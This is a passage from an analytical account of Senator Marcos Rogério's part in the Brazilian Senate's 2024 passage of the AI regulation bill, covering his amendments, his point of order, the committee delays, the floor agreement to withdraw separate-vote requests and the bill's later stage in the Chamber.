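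The pattern is stronger among other senators. On 2 December Mecias de Jesus, Izalci Lucas and Efraim Filho all filed amendments on risk and impact assessments. All three also filed amendments on when a change to an AI system should alter a company's legal role. Gomes treated each set as a single proposal and rejected it. Marcos Rogério signed none of these amendments, which weakens the case that he was the main channel for industry's complaints about regulation.

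Later investigations give a better idea of the scale of lobbying, but they concern other people and mostly other periods. Agência Pública's *The block party* (2025) reports that 15 large technology companies employed at least 75 people in government relations in Brazil, 19 of them at Meta, and that two in three of these employees had previously worked in government. The reporters found them through LinkedIn, so the true number may be higher. Most of the article is about the fake news bill.

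Aos Fatos' *How Big Tech Lobbying Shaped Brazilian Lawmakers’ Positions on AI Rules* (2026) covers the AI bill's time in the Chamber, where entry records show at least 83 visits by lobbyists from six companies between May and October 2025. Vitor Lippi, one of the deputies they met, shared Marcos Rogério's suggestion of dealing with copyright in the copyright statute. Lippi said he met OpenAI's representative only after the hearing at which he spoke, and that his views predated the meeting. The fact that he shares an argument with a company, or with Marcos Rogério, does not disprove his account.

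Lobbying is legal in Brazil, but Congress has not regulated it, and companies do not have to disclose whom they meet or what they ask for. Zanatta told Agência Pública that lobbyists write texts that parliamentary aides then present as their own. None of the three investigations links that practice to an amendment by Marcos Rogério.

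## Requests for delay and the agreement of December 2024

Marcos Rogério began asking for more time in June 2024, when the committee's chair, Carlos Viana, wanted a vote within weeks. The committee did not vote until 5 December. None of Marcos Rogério's formal requests caused the delay, which came mainly from Viana's decisions and from bargaining outside committee meetings.

At the meeting of 18 June, Marcos Rogério said he had filed "a set of requests" about the timetable. According to the Senado Federal's transcript, he did not describe them or ask for a vote on them. He said Gomes had reassured him earlier that day that the report was still open to changes.

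Viana had a deadline because the committee was due to expire in August. He complained that he had been trying for three weeks to have the report read. Some participants in the hearings had already proposed 40 amendments, and he asked what could justify another 40 or 50. Jaques Wagner, the government's leader in the Senate, also wanted a vote before the July recess because he feared that a much weaker AI bill would otherwise prevail.

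The meeting ended in a compromise. Gomes read his report, Viana granted a five-day collective review period, and the committee approved Marcos Pontes's request for five more hearings. Viana warned that the rules allow only one review period.

### The point of order of 9 July

On 4 July Gomes presented changes to his report, and Viana set the vote for Tuesday, 9 July. He stressed that the changes were a supplement, not a new report, as Senado Federal's *20ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) records. Rodrigo Pacheco, the Senate's president, hoped for a floor vote the week after.

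Marcos Rogério interrupted the start of the 9 July meeting with a point of order, a formal complaint that the chair has broken the rules. He argued as follows:

1. A committee decides by majority vote, with a majority of its members present.
2. Members may have one review period of up to five days, although a chair can allow another if the report changes substantially.
3. Granting a review period is part of deciding on a bill, so it needs the same quorum.
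4. The attendance list showed only six members when, in his account, Viana granted a review period on 4 July. That was too few.
5. The decision was therefore void, and the committee had to wait for a meeting with a quorum before granting the review period.

Rogério wanted more time, yet he attacked a decision that had given him some. The five-day review period, counted from 4 July, ended on 9 July, the day of the planned vote. If the review had to start again, the vote would also have to be postponed.

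Viana rejected the point of order, saying he had granted the review period at the "18th meeting" (the June meeting, which the Senate numbers as the 16th) and had only given members more time before the vote on 4 July. Marcos Rogério asked again whether there had been a review period for the new text, and Viana said no. Marcos Rogério replied that his request had then succeeded "in reverse", and put on record that the minutes mentioned no review period.

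Marcos Rogério's quorum argument was reasonable, but Viana avoided it by disputing what had happened on 4 July. Viana never ruled on whether a chair can grant a review period without a majority present.

Viana had already decided that morning to postpone the vote, so the point of order did not cause the postponement either. He announced his decision a few minutes after it was raised. According to the Senado Federal's transcript, he said that senators needed to understand clearly what they were voting on, and that a very controversial bill would not advance on the floor or in the Chamber. If one or two per cent of the text was in doubt, he said, he would rather remove it than endanger the rest.

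Gomes added that a text approved that week would sit idle through the recess and then go to the Chamber, where about ten measures from the Senate were already stuck, including a bill on video-on-demand services that senators had passed unanimously. He thought sending another bill would be useless without at least minimal agreement between the two houses.

Viana said that some people cried censorship to make money on social media, and that the Senate was no place for a "circus ring". Marcos Rogério objected to that expression but thanked him for the extra time. He offered to go through the disputed points with other senators in private before the committee met again.

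### Careful study or stalling

Gomes shared some of Viana's suspicion. In June he found it strange that organisations that had taken part in all the hearings now wanted extensions. He compared the process to a 400-metre hurdles race in which somebody had put all the hurdles in the last ten metres. On 4 July he said that people who would not move forward on points already agreed were stalling or boycotting the bill. He aimed these remarks mainly at outside groups, not at Marcos Rogério.

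One of Marcos Rogério's comments does sound like stalling. In July he said he hoped the bill would go to other committees after this one, although Viana had explained in June that it would go straight to the floor. More committee reviews could have added months, and the members of those committees would have had to learn a subject this committee had already studied for almost a year.

Senators had good reason not to vote on the draft in June. Gomes, its author, admitted that the text he was about to read contained things he disagreed with, because negotiations were still going on. Laércio Oliveira said he would soon be rapporteur for a bill that had spent twelve years in Congress, and that the AI bill was a baby by comparison.

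Marcos Rogério was probably using the time both to study the bill and to bargain over it, but his conduct makes this harder to judge. He told the July meeting that he had read the draft line by line and had all his points ready, but he named none of the articles he wanted to change. He later said that the most heated discussions had taken place away from the committee, where senators could negotiate without turning a technical question into an ideological one. Privacy may well have made compromise easier, but it also meant that people following the public meetings could not tell what he needed the time for.

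Rogério was not responsible for the whole gap between July and late November. Viana was away for almost five months, and Gomes had mentioned in July that Viana was preparing to run for mayor of Belo Horizonte. Brazil held its municipal elections that October.

When Viana returned on 28 November, he declared Marcos Rogério's requests 10 and 11 moot. One asked the committee to postpone the debate and the other to postpone the vote. According to the Senado Federal's transcript, Viana said only that the requests had lost their purpose. This was most likely because the debate and vote in question had been postponed months earlier.

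Viana also ruled out another review period, because Gomes had again presented a supplement rather than a new report. In July Marcos Rogério had ensured that the minutes recorded no review period for the revised text, but this did not help him. Viana gave senators until Monday 2 December to file amendments and set the vote for 3 December.

### The last week in committee

The committee did not vote on 3 December as planned. Senator Rodrigo Cunha said two days later that the bill had not been on Tuesday's agenda and that the extra time had been necessary. The delay helped Marcos Rogério. During those two days, Gomes changed his mind about amendment 157, the source of article 77.

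Viana later said on the Senate floor that he had suspended the meeting when it seemed the bill might bring in rules for social networks. He said he did this so that Gomes could remove the points the bill's opponents doubted, "because I agreed with them". He gave no date, and his description could fit July or December. Either way, his account is hard to reconcile with his attack on the critics' motives on 5 December.

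At the 78-minute meeting of 5 December, Randolfe Rodrigues announced that he wanted to reopen Marcos Rogério's amendments 153 and 157 on the Senate floor. Marcos Rogério did not object, calling this a natural part of making laws. He said he hoped the full Senate would keep his changes, though it might not, and added that it might also change some passages he disliked.

The committee then approved the report by symbolic vote, which Viana chose because the senators had reached a consensus, so the Senate's transcript does not show how each member voted. Marcos Rogério made his support clear in his speech, calling the report "the possible text" for the committee to approve and praising Gomes for building agreement.

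The government's allies wanted to move quickly. The committee approved two requests for urgency, which allows the Senate to vote on a bill without the usual waiting periods. Randolfe had made request number 13 and Rogério Carvalho number 14, and the floor approved both the same day. Randolfe had hoped for a final vote that day, but Pacheco put it off until 10 December after several senators asked for time to read the new text.

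### The agreement on the floor

The extra five days came with a condition. Gomes told the Senate on 10 December that, as part of the agreement to postpone the vote, senators would withdraw all their requests for separate votes. The record of that session, Senado Federal's *179ª Sessão Deliberativa Ordinária* (2024), shows three parties giving up requests:

| Party | Amendment | Subject |
|---|---|---|
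| Liberal Party | 229 | Changing or removing the copyright rules |
| Workers' Party | 243 | Protecting children from risky AI systems |
| Progressistas, a right-wing party | 239 | Limiting how regulators could add high-risk uses, and limiting the coordinating authority's powers |

Carlos Portinho, a Liberal Party senator from Rio de Janeiro, checked with Gomes that everybody was withdrawing before he gave up amendment 229. Rogério Carvalho then withdrew the Workers' Party's request without argument. Damares Alves, a right-wing senator who had supported his amendment, said she was sad about the withdrawal but accepted it because another bill on children's online safety had already gone to the Chamber. That bill became the 2025 law on digital platforms and children.

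None of the three requests concerned information integrity. Senators had filed amendments on it, but Gomes recommended rejecting them whichever way they pointed:

| Provision | Committee text, 5 December | Change proposed on the floor | Senate text, 10 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information integrity as a foundation of the law, and its definition | Kept | Amendment 201: delete | Kept |
| AI in internet applications on the high-risk list | Removed | Amendment 217: restore | Still removed |
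| Article 15's criterion on information integrity and free expression, and the duties in article 31 | Removed | Amendment 218: restore | Still removed |
| Article 77, on rules for online content | Added | None in Gomes's review of the floor amendments | Kept |

The Senate left the committee's agreement on information integrity unchanged. Randolfe's promised challenge to amendments 153 and 157 never came to a separate vote.

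The committee's text was the starting point, so the agreement most helped whichever side had already won a point there and could have lost it in a separate vote. This favoured Marcos Rogério on information integrity and the government on copyright. The senator had expected copyright to come up again on the floor, but his party dropped the matter.

Humberto Costa more or less described this exchange from the government's side. He still wanted social networks on the high-risk list and human review for workers, but he called copyright fundamental and said it would be very good if nobody forced a separate vote. He reminded colleagues with ties to gospel and country musicians that those artists earn their living from copyright too.

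The government's allies gave up more than the opposition on the regulation of platforms, at least for the moment. In return, they avoided a fight over copyright that they might have lost, and they got a general AI bill through the Senate before the year ended. Both sides could tell their supporters that the Chamber might still change the text.

Gomes made more definite concessions to Progressistas. Esperidião Amin, a senator from the party who represents Santa Catarina, compared the proposed SIA to Orwell's Big Brother. He also objected that Brazil's constitution lets only the president propose the creation of public bodies. Gomes changed the text to authorise the executive to create the SIA, rather than creating it directly. This answered the objection but made the network of regulators depend on a further step by the government. Gomes also promised to use some of Amin's suggestions about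 which systems should not count as high-risk.

The agreement did not satisfy Eduardo Girão, a right-wing senator from Ceará for the Novo party. He asked for one more debate on the following Monday and a vote on the Tuesday, saying that senators outside the committee had not had enough time. He wanted to invite eleven organisations, including the software association ABES and CNI, all of which represented businesses or promoted their interests.

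Pacheco refused Girão's request. Besides the committee's own hearings, he cited twelve by the commission of jurists and a debate on the Senate floor on 11 June. By then Girão's request was much weaker than the June requests had been. Gomes said that the groups on the list had each had at least five chances to speak, and another day with the same groups was unlikely to produce an argument senators had not heard. But Girão had a point about the final wording, because Gomes was still accepting changes during the debate.

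Girão announced that he would vote against the bill, which he said left room for "disguised censorship". He credited Marcos Rogério with working alongside Gomes to improve it, but he and Marcos Rogério evidently disagreed about whether the improvements were enough. Viana answered that no line of the bill put free expression at risk.

The Senate approved the bill by symbolic vote, so there is no record of how Marcos Rogério voted. He was not among the ten senators whom Pacheco listed as speakers when the debate opened, and Portinho spoke for the Liberal Party on the separate votes. The best evidence of Marcos Rogério's position is his speech in committee five days earlier.

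### In the Chamber of Deputies

Gomes expected the bill to return to the Senate in the first half of 2025, although he had warned about Senate measures stuck in the Chamber. The Senate sent the text to the Chamber in March 2025, and the Chamber gave it to a special committee that began work in May. Luísa Canziani chaired the committee, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro was its rapporteur. The committee held hearings during the rest of the year, but Ribeiro had not presented his report by the end of 2025.

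The government sent Congress a separate bill in December 2025 to create the SIA. Because the bill came from the president, it dealt with the constitutional problem Amin had raised a year earlier.

At the end of 2025, Marcos Rogério's changes were still in the text before the Chamber of Deputies. The Chamber can restore the provisions he removed, delete article 77 or, as he had wanted, move copyright to another law. If it amends the bill, the Senate can accept or reject those amendments but cannot add new ones. Marcos Rogério's eight-year Senate term ends in January 2027, so he would not take part in any such vote after that month.
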